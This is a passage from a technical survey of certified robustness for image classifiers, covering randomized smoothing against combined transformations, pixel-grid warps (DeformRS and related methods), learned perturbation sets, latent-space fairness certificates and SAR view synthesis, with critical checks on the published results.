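G measures the distance the attack has covered, and the right side is the distance it must cover to change the majority vote. For Gaussian noise and a single additive parameter, F(w) = σΦ⁻¹(w) and G(β) = |β|, so the test gives the familiar radius. G never decreases along the path, so passing the test at the endpoint certifies every earlier point.

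Gamma correction followed by a contrast change is a case where a numerical method is useful. If the attacker applies power t₁ and contrast factor c₁, and the classifier then applies t₂ and c₂, the total power is t₁t₂ and the total contrast factor is c₂ · c₁^(t₂). The classifier's random power t₂ acts on the attacker's contrast factor, so the simple change of width that Li and colleagues used no longer describes the noise.

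The certificate is less rigorous, however, because Korzh and colleagues estimate F and G from random samples and a grid of parameters, and their stated confidence of 99.9% applies only to the vote count. In the appendix to the preprint, *General Lipschitz* (2023), they analyse the numerical error and show that it shrinks with more samples, but they do not subtract a bound on this error from the certified range.

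They certified 500 ImageNet pictures with 1,000 votes each. A dash means that they give no figure for Li and colleagues' method.

| Combination | Range | Korzh and colleagues | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast, brightness | factor 0.6 to 1.4; ±0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Gamma, contrast | power 0.8 to 1.4; factor 0.6 to 2.0 | 62% | – |
| Brightness, translation | ±0.2; ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% |
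| Contrast, translation | factor 0.8 to 1.2; ±25 pixels | 9% | – |
| Contrast, brightness, translation | factor 0.8 to 1.2; ±0.2; ±15 pixels | 6% | – |
| Contrast, brightness, translation, blur | factor 0.95 to 1.05; ±0.1; ±3 pixels; blur 1 to 3 | 20% | – |

When contrast and brightness changes are combined, Korzh and colleagues' method beats Li and colleagues' by about 15 pictures out of 500, and *GSmooth* ties with Korzh and colleagues' at 62%. On CIFAR-10, Korzh and colleagues' method scores 85.5% and Li and colleagues' scores 83.4%.

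A tighter proof cannot explain the gap between 46% and 2% for brightness with translation. This combination is additive and the noise is Gaussian, so Li and colleagues' condition is already essentially the best derivable from the vote share alone. The 46% is also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. If the translation noise has a standard deviation of 30 pixels, a shift of 56 pixels both across and down requires 99.6% of the votes, but 1,000 unanimous votes support a lower bound of only about 99.3%. Numerical error, a narrower range of shifts, or different settings for the two methods could explain the discrepancy.

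Wide contrast changes combined with translation gave poor results. Korzh and colleagues attribute this to too much smoothing, which often leaves the correct class with fewer than half the votes even before an attack. Their 20% for all four transformations is lower than Li and colleagues' 32.8%, which covers wider ranges of contrast, brightness and translation. However, Li and colleagues used a hundred times as many votes.

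### Combinations that remain out of reach

Korzh and colleagues' method works only for resolvable transformations, which excludes rotation and scaling on a pixel grid. Combining rotation with translation is a problem for parameter noise even without a grid. If an attacker shifts a picture ten pixels to the right and the classifier then rotates it a quarter turn anticlockwise, the shift points up. Fischer and colleagues' theorem requires the parameters of successive transformations to add, but here the total shift depends on the classifier's angle. On a pixel grid, resampling also invalidates the more general proofs for resolvable transformations.

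Li and colleagues suggest smoothing over the resolvable parameters and sampling the others. In principle, this covers all the transformations they discuss at once, but they never sample more than one parameter in their experiments. Smoothing over another parameter requires a larger majority, while sampling another one multiplies the number of votes. Certifying rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10 took 556 sampled angles and an average of 53 seconds per picture. Pairing each angle with 556 scaling factors would take about 309,000 votes and, at the same speed, eight hours per picture.

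The experiments mainly tested one or two transformations at a time, partly because longer combinations produce pictures that even people find hard to recognise. That reason is fair for strong blur combined with strong contrast changes, but less convincing for rotation, scaling and translation, since a camera that tilts and moves closer produces all three in an ordinary photograph. A grid with only 20 values for each of the six parameters of a general affine map would need 64 million votes per picture.

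## Can smoothing certify arbitrary warps of the pixel grid?

DeformRS, by Alfarra and colleagues, certifies all six parameters of an affine map at once, using the usual 100,000 votes. It also has a version for warps that follow no formula. Both versions add noise to the positions from which the computer reads pixel values, and they depend on an assumption about the attacker that neither Li and colleagues nor Fischer and colleagues make.

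### Noise on the coordinates

A warp assigns a displacement v(p) to every pixel position p, and these displacements together form a vector field. The colour at p in the new picture is the colour at p + v(p) in the old one. If every displacement is (1, 0), the picture shifts by one pixel. For a rotation, the displacements grow with distance from the centre. The position p + v(p) usually falls between pixels, so the colour there is found by bilinear interpolation.

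Let I(x, q) be the picture we get by reading x at a list of positions q. If p is now the list of all pixel positions, I(x, p) is x itself. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier f gives most often to

I(x, p + ε),

where ε contains two random numbers for each pixel, one horizontal and one vertical. If the attacker warps the picture by a field ψ, the classifier votes on I(x, p + ψ + ε) instead.

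The proof keeps x fixed and treats f(I(x, q)) as a function of the coordinates q. The attacker adds ψ to these coordinates and the classifier adds ε, just as both add numbers to the pixel values in ordinary smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' theorem works for any base classifier, so the interpolation can simply count as part of it. With Gaussian noise, the label is safe if

‖ψ‖₂ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

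With uniform noise, which draws each coordinate's shift evenly from −λ to λ, it is safe if

‖ψ‖₁ < λ(p_A − p_B),

where the ℓ1 norm ‖ψ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the displacements.

The uniform certificate is easiest to follow with a single number, such as a rotation angle. With λ = 18°, the random angles fill a window 36° wide. Suppose p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. An attack of 14.4° shifts the window by 40% of its width, so 40% of the votes come from angles outside the original window. In the worst case, the top class loses 40 percentage points and the runner-up gains them, which leaves both at 50%. The certified radius is therefore λ(p_A − p_B) = 18° × 0.8 = 14.4°, and it cannot exceed λ even when the vote is unanimous.

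### Why full vector fields allow only slight warps

A vector field for a CIFAR-10 image contains 2,048 numbers, and one for an ImageNet image contains 100,352. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel displaces all 1,024 pixels by one unit, so the field has an ℓ2 norm of √1024 = 32. On ImageNet, the same shift has a norm of 224.

Certifying a radius of 32 requires σ of about 8.4 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width, even with 100,000 unanimous votes. Each pixel would then take its colour from a random place far from its own. The uniform certificate is worse here, because a one-pixel shift has an ℓ1 norm of 1,024 and λ would have to be larger than that.

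Alfarra and colleagues certified 90% of MNIST pictures and 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 2. An attacker could reach this radius, for example, by moving every pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture by a sixteenth of a pixel, or by moving only a 4 by 4 patch by half a pixel. Alfarra and colleagues describe the warps this version certifies as generally imperceptible, but argue that certifying them is still worthwhile because real attacks can take this form.

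On CIFAR-10, more noise raised the average certified radius from 3.7 with σ = 1.6 to 14.6 with σ = 14.4. Even a warp of size 14.6, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel by less than half a pixel. Noise of 14.4 pixels leaves hardly any shapes recognisable, so the network was presumably relying on colour. On MNIST, where digits have only their shape, the average radius fell from 4.0 with σ = 1.4 to 1.1 with σ = 4.2.

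### Warps with few parameters

The other version of DeformRS avoids this problem by adding noise to the parameters that generate the field. If v_φ is the field for parameter φ, the base classifier votes on I(x, p + v_{φ+ε}(p)). The same two certificates hold, but the norm now measures the change in φ, so a one-pixel shift has a norm of 1 regardless of image size.

For these experiments, Alfarra and colleagues trained networks on pictures distorted by the same kind of random warps used in the vote. They used uniform noise for rotation and scaling and Gaussian noise for shifts. For each range, they trained several networks with different amounts of noise and reported the best result. The table's last column gives the figures they list for Li and colleagues, whose certificates cover a different attacker.

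| Dataset | Change | DeformRS, certified | Li and colleagues, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| | Scaling ±20% | 98.7% | 96.8% |
| | Shift up to 5 pixels | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 91.8% | 63.8% |
| | Scaling ±20% | 90.3% | 58.4% |
| | Shift up to 5 pixels | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet | Rotation ±10° | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| | Scaling ±15% | 42.8% | 31.0% |
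| | Shift up to 5 pixels | 48.2% | 63.3% |

Li and colleagues later raised their figure for rotation on CIFAR-10 to 70.6%.

On CIFAR-10, DeformRS certified at least 80% of pictures for rotations of up to 100°. The width of the noise helps explain this. If λ were 180°, the random angles would cover the full circle, and adding the attacker's angle would not change their distribution. With noise this wide, the label is stable almost automatically, and certified accuracy depends mainly on how well the network recognises pictures at random orientations. ImageNet networks are much worse at this. With λ = 162°, the average certified radius was 132° on CIFAR-10 and 45° on ImageNet.

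On ImageNet, DeformRS did worse against shifts than Li and colleagues' method. Its smoothed classifiers labeled only about 52% of the images correctly even without an attack, which Alfarra and colleagues attribute to poor training of the base network.

### Affine maps and cosine waves

An affine map displaces the pixel at (n, m) by (an + bm + e, cn + dm + f). Alfarra and colleagues add Gaussian noise to all six parameters and certify a radius for √(a² + b² + c² + d² + e² + f²). They scale each picture's coordinates to run from −1 to 1 in both directions.

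On MNIST, they certified 90% of pictures at a radius of 0.3. This covers every shift of up to 4.2 pixels. It also covers every rotation of up to about 12° and every scaling of up to 21%, as long as the attacker makes only one of these changes. A combination uses up more of the radius. For a rotation by θ followed by scaling by α and a shift of length t, the norm is

√(2 + 2α² − 4α cos θ + t²).

For rotations of up to 10°, scaling of up to 20% and shifts of up to about 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 (4 on MNIST), the size of the warp is at most 0.503. Smoothing certified 79.8% of MNIST images and 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius. It could not certify any ImageNet images that far, because the largest noise used there was σ = 0.06, for which even 100,000 unanimous votes give a radius of about 0.23.

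Smaller combinations were much easier to certify. Certifying a picture against shearing by up to 2% and rotation by up to 2° needs a radius of only 0.065, and they certified 91.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 43.6% of ImageNet pictures. The only earlier method they found for such combinations, a deterministic verifier, had certified 54.2% on CIFAR-10.

Using one radius for all six affine parameters is convenient, but it requires more robustness than necessary. A classifier certified for a stated range of rotations, scalings and shifts must also resist every other affine map with the same norm, including strong shears that the attacker never uses.

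Affine maps keep straight lines straight. To certify warps that bend them, Alfarra and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform to build the displacement field from cosine waves. They keep only the k × k lowest-frequency waves for the horizontal displacements and the same number for the vertical ones, which gives 2k² parameters. When k = 2, there are eight parameters, four for the horizontal displacements and four for the vertical ones. In each set of four waves, one is constant across the image, one varies from left to right, one varies from top to bottom, and one varies both ways.

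They certified 90% of MNIST pictures and 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.2 in these eight coefficients. They acknowledge that this radius is hard to translate into a visible amount of warping, so they show random examples from the certified range. The digits look like different people's handwriting, and the CIFAR-10 pictures appear to ripple.

### One interpolation or two

All these certificates assume that the attack ψ and the noise ε are added together before x is resampled, so x is resampled only once, to give I(x, p + ψ + ε). But an attacker who uploads a warped picture supplies x′ = I(x, p + ψ). The classifier then has to resample x′, and I(x′, p + ε) is a different picture. It would need the original x to compute the votes that the theorem describes.

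Alfarra and colleagues state that their attacker "can only access the parameters of the transformation function". This means the attacker chooses the parameters, and the classifier makes its random copies by transforming the unmodified original with parameters sampled around that choice.

The second interpolation blurs the picture, as it did for rotation. Better interpolation can largely prevent this for shifts, as *GAN-based iterative motion estimation in HASTE MRI* (2024) explains, but the attacker chooses how to make x′. x′ also lacks anything the attack pushes out of the frame, whereas in the theorem a random warp in the opposite direction brings it back.

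For many warps, the assumption matters even without a pixel grid. If an attacker scales a picture by 1.2 and the classifier then scales it by 1.5, the total factor is 1.8, but the theorem adds the changes, 0.2 and 0.5, and gets 1.7. Adding changes in this way also lets DeformRS certify rotation combined with translation, which Fischer and colleagues' theorem could not. DeformRS adds the changes in shift and the changes in angle separately, before it warps the picture.

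The assumption is harmless in one case, when the attacker shifts the picture by a whole number of pixels. Then x′ has the same pixel values as x in new places, and resampling it gives the same result as resampling x once, except for the pixels lost at the edges.

Fischer and colleagues' experiment with BaseSPT suggests how much the second interpolation matters for rotation. They computed radii as if rotations were additive, which gives the same radii as DeformRS with Gaussian noise on the angle, and those radii failed for almost half of the CIFAR-10 pictures they tested. DeformRS's theorem is sound for the attacker it describes, but the 91.8% on CIFAR-10 is not guaranteed for pictures that arrive already rotated.

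Li and colleagues' certificate does cover an uploaded picture, because their classifier only adds noise to the pixel values of x′, without resampling it. The noise lowers accuracy, which probably explains much of DeformRS's lead on CIFAR-10. Alfarra and colleagues call Li and colleagues' method and two others "not directly comparable to ours due to a different threat model", and say they include them for completeness.

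DeformRS treats Mohapatra and colleagues' deterministic verifier as comparable, and outscores it on CIFAR-10 by 91.8% to 21.8% for rotations of up to 10°. Both papers define the same attack, in which someone picks a parameter to make the classifier mislabel the transformed picture. But the verifier checks a network that classifies the transformed picture directly, so its guarantee, unlike DeformRS's, also holds for an uploaded picture.

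*General Lipschitz* instead applies the random transformation to the image that the attacker has already transformed, so it is limited to resolvable transformations.

### Where the assumption holds

Alfarra and colleagues defend their formulation by citing attacks on simulators and on face recognition, where the attacker chooses a scene parameter such as the pose of a face. A simulator can render new views around any pose the attacker picks, so it doesn't have to resample a finished image.

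Something similar happens in software that straightens photographs. Suppose a phone stores the raw picture and rotates it by the angle that its tilt sensor measured. An error in that angle, accidental or malicious, enters the calculation before the only resampling. If the classifier adds its random angles at the same point, the certificate covers the error exactly. But the certificate is of little use in a system that has the original and doesn't need to warp it, because the classifier can label the original.

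The assumption is also harmless for data without a pixel grid. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a cloud of 3D points needs no interpolation.

DeformRS also avoids the Lipschitz constants and sampled angles that Li and colleagues' method requires. It needs only a formula for the displacements, and the number of votes does not grow with the number of parameters.

### A deterministic certificate for vector fields

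*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) certified robustness to general vector fields before DeformRS, without using randomized smoothing. It limits how far any single pixel can move instead of the norm of the whole field. In the main experiments, each pixel may move by up to δ horizontally and up to δ vertically, so a half-pixel shift counts as 0.5 whatever the size of the image.

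The method first computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take. Within each square of four neighbouring pixels, bilinear interpolation takes its extreme values on the boundary of the area the pixel can reach. When that area is a rectangle, checking the corners is enough. A verifier then passes these ranges through the network, layer by layer, and checks that the correct class always scores highest.

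For greyscale pictures, the ranges are exact as long as neighbouring pixels may move independently, because every picture within them comes from some vector field. In a colour picture, a pixel's three colour values have to move together, so the ranges also include pictures that no warp can produce. Ruoss and colleagues sampled 10,000 random fields with δ = 1 and found that the resulting values spanned about 99% of the ranges. This shows that each range is tight on its own, but it doesn't measure how many impossible colour combinations the verifier has to consider.

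Fields in which every pixel moves independently also produce images whose raggedness is easy to see, so Ruoss and colleagues certify smooth fields too, in which the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in each direction. They bound each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of its displacement, which lets the verifier account for the limit on neighbouring displacements.

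The table shows the percentage of 100 test pictures from each dataset that they certified with their more precise verifier. They used a small network for each dataset.

| Largest displacement δ | MNIST, any field | MNIST, γ = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, any field | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | 97% | 99% | 47% | 70% |
| 0.4 pixels | 89% | 98% | 38% | 67% |
| 0.5 pixels | 76% | 88% | 32% | 53% |

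The CIFAR-10 network classifies 42.6% of clean pictures correctly, so these percentages are presumably shares of only the pictures it gets right. If so, its certified accuracy over all pictures ranges from about 14% to 30%.

These figures are lower than the 60% that DeformRS certified on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2, but they cover much larger warps of the whole picture. With δ = 0.5, every pixel can move half a pixel both horizontally and vertically, which gives a displacement field with an ℓ2 norm of about 23. DeformRS allows larger displacements only when they affect a few pixels. For example, at a radius of 2, one pixel can move by two pixels if all the others stay still.

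Ruoss and colleagues' certificate has no sampling error, and it also holds for a picture that the attacker has already warped, because the network classifies that picture without resampling it. However, the certificate works only for networks that a verifier can handle. Computing the pixel ranges for an ImageNet picture takes at most 0.02 seconds, but they did not try ImageNet because networks trained to be robust on it had very low accuracy.

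For rotations, they recommend specialised methods instead. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 10° moves the middle of each edge by 2.8 pixels, more than five times the largest displacement they certified on that dataset.

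## What if the transformation has no convenient formula?

The certificates so far depend on a formula, either for the combined effect of applying a transformation twice or for where each pixel's colour comes from. Some transformations have neither formula. Zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a camera zooms during the exposure, is easy to program as the average of many slightly enlarged copies of a picture, but two zoom blurs in a row don't equal any single zoom blur. For changes in lighting or viewpoint, there is often no program, only photographs of the same scene under different conditions.

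In both cases, researchers have trained a neural network to produce the change and then smoothed over that network's inputs. The certificate covers the changes the network can produce, which may differ from those that occur in reality.

### A surrogate for the transformation

Hao, Ying and colleagues developed *GSmooth* for changes that a program can produce. They run the program on many pictures at random strengths and train a surrogate model to imitate it. For a picture x and a parameter θ, the surrogate computes

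H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₂ turns the picture into a long list of numbers, called the hidden code. F₁ turns the parameter into a list of the same length, and H turns the sum of the two back into a picture. H is a large image-to-image network, while F₁ and F₂ are small. Hao and colleagues found that F₁ can be linear, F₁(θ) = A₁θ + b₁, without making the imitation worse. The parameter then affects the picture only by shifting the hidden code in a fixed direction.

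Suppose the attacker transforms an input with strength ξ and submits the result, y. The smoothed classifier runs y through the surrogate at random strengths θ, so the hidden code is A₁θ + b₁ + F₂(y). If raising ξ by a small amount moved F₂(y) by exactly A₁ times that amount, the attack would only shift the centre of the noise on θ, and the basic Gaussian proof would apply. For zoom blur, the code also moves in directions that no change in θ can reproduce.

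Hao and colleagues therefore add a second Gaussian noise, θ′, directly to the hidden code. It has as many components as the picture has pixel values, so it can account for movement in any direction. The attack now shifts the centre of θ by the change in ξ, and the centre of θ′ by whatever movement is left over. If the two noises have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined shift per unit of ξ, counted in standard deviations, is at most

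M* = max over ξ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖∂F₂(y)/∂ξ − A₁‖²/σ₂²).

The term inside the norm is the leftover movement per unit of ξ. The label is safe for every ‖ξ‖₂ up to

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2M*).

If σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1, and one class gets 90% of the votes and another gets 10%, then R is 0.64 when nothing is left over. This is the same as for an additive transformation. A leftover movement of 0.1 per unit of ξ reduces R to 0.57, and a movement of 0.4 reduces it to 0.29. More hidden noise would make this reduction smaller, but would also make the pictures harder to recognise. In tests on rotational blur, the smear left by a camera that turns during the exposure, medium amounts of both kinds of noise worked best.

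The classifier applies its own transformation to the picture the attacker has already transformed, so this certificate, unlike DeformRS's, covers an uploaded picture. But M* depends on the original picture, so the published accuracies are distributional guarantees.

### What the surrogate's error does to the radius

A real zoom blur differs slightly from the surrogate's version. If the ℓ2 distance between them is always below a small number ε, Hao and colleagues show that the radius for the real transformation is at least

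R(1 − Aε),

where A depends on how steeply the surrogate's layers respond to their inputs, but not on the classifier. If Aε is 0.1, for example, the certified range shrinks by at most a tenth.

Hao and colleagues apply this correction to their results and describe its effect as negligible in practice, but they publish no values for ε or A. A proof would also need an ε that holds for every strength in the range, but measuring the error at sampled strengths gives only an estimate.

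M* has a similar problem because Hao and colleagues search for this maximum numerically and can miss it. If their M* is too small, the certified radius is too large. Li and colleagues' certificate for rotation instead uses a proven bound to cover the angles between the sampled ones.

### Certified accuracy for blur and pixelation

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes. Each range is in the units of that transformation's parameter, so the ranges can't be compared between rows.

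| Transformation | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | up to 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus blur | up to 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | up to 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation | up to 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Rotation | ±50° on MNIST, ±10° on the others | 95.7% | 65.6% | 33.2% |
| Rotation, Li and colleagues' method | same | 97.4% | 70.6% | 36.7% |
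| Scaling | ±30% | 95.9% | 54.3% | 31.2% |
| Scaling, Li and colleagues' method | same | 97.2% | 58.8% | 37.8% |

None of the earlier methods that Hao and colleagues compared could certify any pictures for the first four transformations. For rotation and scaling, *GSmooth* scored slightly lower than Li and colleagues' method. Hao and colleagues suggest this may be because Li and colleagues derived a more elaborate Lipschitz bound for rotation.

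A tighter proof would hardly help with defocus blur, because the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier got 25.5% of pictures right under a gradient attack on the blur's strength, only half a point above its certified accuracy. An ordinary network got 16.6%. For rotational blur, the smoothed classifier got 45.0% and the ordinary one 33.1%, and for pixelation 49.2% and 38.2%. In all three cases, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack.

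Pixelation of such small pictures may not need a surrogate. If the program shrinks a 32-pixel-wide picture to a whole number of pixels across and then enlarges it, there are only 32 possible results, and a computer can test them all, as it can for whole-pixel shifts.

### Learning the change from pairs of photographs

A surrogate needs a program to imitate, but the method in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) needs only pairs of pictures, each showing the same thing before and after a change. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. An encoder takes both pictures and produces a latent code, a list of numbers that describes the change. A decoder takes the first picture and the code and is trained to reproduce the second picture. A third network takes only the first picture and predicts which codes are likely.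 Training penalises codes that are far from this prediction.

After training, the decoder g can apply new changes to any picture x. Let u be a latent code, measured in standard deviations from the predicted centre. The learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ r}.

Every code in a ball of radius r stands for one plausible change. Wong and Kolter make r just large enough to include the codes of all pairs in a held-out set.

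The decoder g can be treated as part of the base classifier, as interpolation is in DeformRS, so smoothing needs no new theorem. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction on g(u, x) over random Gaussian codes u, and the usual formula gives a certified radius in the latent space.

Wong and Kolter tested this on CIFAR-10 with twelve corruptions at their highest severity, including blurs, fog, snow and JPEG compression. A quarter of the corrupted pictures have codes within 2.7 of the centre, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. The table shows certified accuracy at these radii, with 10,000 votes per picture.

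| Latent noise σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% at radius 2.7 may be a copying error, because it equals the clean accuracy. For both figures to be right, every correctly classified picture would need at least 80% of the votes. Yet fewer than half of all pictures reached the 89% needed for radius 3.9.

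The radius also determines which corruptions the guarantee covers, because the codes for different types typically lie at different distances from the centre. A ball of radius 5 contains all the codes for defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out those for fog, frost and snow. The certificates therefore mostly cover mild blurs and compression, and hardly any weather effects.

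At radius 10.2, certification would have required a unanimous vote even with the largest noise, and no picture got one. Wong and Kolter suggest that the random codes were too long, and put their length at about 23. That is the typical length for σ = 1 in a latent space of about 500 dimensions, the size of their decoder's input. But with σ = 3.19, the typical length is about 71, far outside the learned ball of radius 28, so the classifier was voting on pictures from codes unlike any the decoder had learned to use.

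Training against attacks in the latent space gave much higher accuracy but no guarantee. A network trained this way classified 66.1% of pictures correctly under attack at radius 3.9 and 55.6% at radius 10.2, compared with 17.8% and 10.1% for an ordinary network.

For lighting, Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each lit in 25 ways. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting, and 12.4% correctly with a certificate at the radius that contains half of the lighting codes. An unsmoothed network trained against latent attacks labelled 39.4% correctly under attack at the same radius.

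### Does the classifier need the original picture?

Wong and Kolter's certification procedure assumes that every random copy is generated from the original picture x. If an attacker uploads the changed picture x′ = g(u, x), the classifier can only apply the decoder to x′, which adds a second change. The theorem does not cover votes on the resulting copies. DeformRS makes the same assumption for warps, but uses bilinear interpolation instead of a decoder.

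Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* by using Glow, a generative model that converts an image to a latent code and back without loss. They aim to certify that a face classifier gives the same answer when only an attribute such as skin tone or apparent age changes. To find the latent direction for pale skin, they subtract the average code of faces without pale skin from the average code of faces with it.

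If a is this direction, the change is additive: moving a code by t·a and then by s·a is the same as moving it by (t + s)·a. Encoding an altered face recovers its exact position on the line, as long as the pixel values keep their full precision. The classifier doesn't need the original, so the certificate can also serve as an individual guarantee.

Peychev and colleagues smooth in two stages. The first, called center smoothing, moves the code by random amounts along a, passes each result through a network that describes the face in 512 numbers, and takes the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of these descriptions. A theorem limits how far this centre can move when the attribute changes by up to a set amount. The second stage classifies the centre with ordinary Gaussian smoothing. If the certified radius exceeds the limit on the centre's movement, every face on that stretch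 of the line gets the same label.

One experiment tested a smile classifier on 312 faces. With standard training, 0.6% of the faces could be certified against changes in skin tone. Training that pulls the descriptions of similar faces together raised this share to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. For skin tone, age and blond hair combined, the certified share rose from zero to 86.5%. These shares are not certified accuracies, because they count every face whose label is provably stable, even if the label is wrong.

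### Measuring how faithful the model is

None of these proofs shows that the generator matches real-world changes, so a classifier certified against generated fog can fail in real fog that the generator never learned to produce.

Wong and Kolter measure this separately. For each test pair, they search the latent ball for the code whose picture is closest to the real changed picture. The mean squared difference per pixel value is 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. To check whether real changes are typical under the model, they also measure the error for random codes, which is 0.029 for corruptions and 0.049 for lighting. They prove that a model with a low enough training loss must do well on both measures, but note that real models may not reach the theoretical limit.

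An error of 0.005 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of somewhere between 1 and 4 on a CIFAR-10 picture, depending on how Wong and Kolter scaled the pixel values. That is larger than the radius of 0.64 in the worked example of pixel smoothing. The latent certificate covers the closest picture that the model can produce, but the real corrupted picture typically lies well away from it. A second certificate, against pixel changes, would have to cover the gap. The errors are also averages, so some pictures have larger ones.

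Wong and Kolter prefer a ball that is too large to one that is too small, so that the set doesn't leave out real changes. The classifier must then also withstand changes that may never occur. At the full radius for lighting, for example, the worst-case pictures have dark shadows that begin to hide the objects.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) defend learned sets against this objection in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. They check the generator and classifier together using a deterministic verifier instead of smoothing. They accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that a failed check is still useful because it produces a specific picture that the classifier gets wrong. A person can look at the picture, decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault, and improve it. Wu and colleagues also want people to validate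 the generated pictures, as engineers in industry already validate formal specifications.

This reply is persuasive when a check fails, but a successful check leaves no picture to inspect, so a kind of fog missing from the generator goes unnoticed. Looking at generated pictures can show that they are realistic, but not that they cover all outdoor conditions. Testing their coverage takes new photographs, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge can be costly to collect.

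Their own checks succeeded only for small changes and small networks. Of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, they verified 84 against learned fog at a latent radius of 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. These radii can't be compared with Wong and Kolter's, because every generator has its own latent scale. Developers of verifiers have still adopted the approach. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark based on a generator that shears MNIST digits. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) describes another deterministic method, which reorganises the latent space so that each kind of change has its own direction.

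How well researchers can measure a generator's fidelity depends on what they can compare its output with. Hao and colleagues can test their surrogate on as many pictures as they like, because a program computes the correct output. Wong and Kolter have only the pairs in their datasets. Peychev and colleagues have no photographs of the same person with a different skin tone, so they inspected the generated faces by eye. They warn that their certificates may not always hold in the real world. Moving along the direction for one attribute can also change others, because an average over young faces differs from an average over older ones in more than age.

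Better generators have not removed the problem, which the 2025 thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* still lists as a limitation. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define changes in colour, style, texture or background, and allows for a limited mismatch between the modelled change and the intended one. But there is no standard measure of how much a picture's style has changed, so the check on whether the prompts produce the right change is partly visual.

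### Voting over synthesised views

Smoothing often uses diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, to clean the noisy copies before the classifier sees them. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this, and its certificate still covers pixel changes. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) is closer to Wong and Kolter's approach. It certifies classifiers in the latent space of an image generator and under random flips of the concepts that describe a picture.

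Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, use a diffusion model to make the copies. They work with synthetic aperture radar, which sends out pulses from a moving platform and builds a picture from the echoes. The same vehicle can look very different from another direction or height. The model takes one radar picture and its recorded viewing angles, and generates pictures of how the vehicle might look from other angles. A classifier labels each picture, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

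They tested ten types of military vehicle. The attacks either changed pixel values or added false radar reflections that are physically plausible.

| Attack | No defence | One view | Ten views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Strongest pixel attack | 0.0% | 82.4% | 94.2% |
| Three false reflections, optimised directly | 30.5% | 75.3% | 85.6% |
| Three false reflections, through a radar model | 27.7% | 81.1% | 92.7% |

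They also report that Gaussian pixel noise did much worse, but that comparison is weak. Noise with σ = 0.02 reduced accuracy to 20% even without an attack, which suggests they hadn't trained the network on noisy pictures, the standard remedy.

The method has no certificate. Smoothing proofs work because the attack only shifts the centre of a known noise distribution. Here the attacker changes the picture that goes into the generator, and nobody has bounded how much this can change the generated views. The method doesn't certify against a change of viewpoint either. The random angles don't depend on the angle of the input, so a perfect generator would produce the same range of views from any starting viewpoint, and the vote would never change. With a real generator, a proof would need a bound on how much the views differ between starting viewpoints.

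The accuracies under attack are only upper bounds, and probably loose ones, because the attacks targeted the classifier without the generator. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for a change that makes the generator produce an image of the wrong vehicle. Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

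## How does smoothing certify against Wasserstein perturbations?

A learned generator covers only the kinds of change in its training data. Another way to cover many changes at once is to limit the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves between pixels and how far, whatever caused the movement. A slight shift, rotation or distortion moves brightness only a short way, so its Wasserstein distance is small even if nearly every pixel value changes. A large enough certificate in this distance would cover all of these changes without a formula or model for any of them.

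### The cost of moving pixel mass

Think of a greyscale picture as a heap of sand on every pixel, with more sand on brighter pixels. First divide all pixel values by their sum, so that the total mass is 1. A transport plan Π then lists the amount of mass Π_ij that goes from each pixel i to each pixel j. If C_ij is the distance between the two pixels, the 1-Wasserstein distance between pictures x and x′ is

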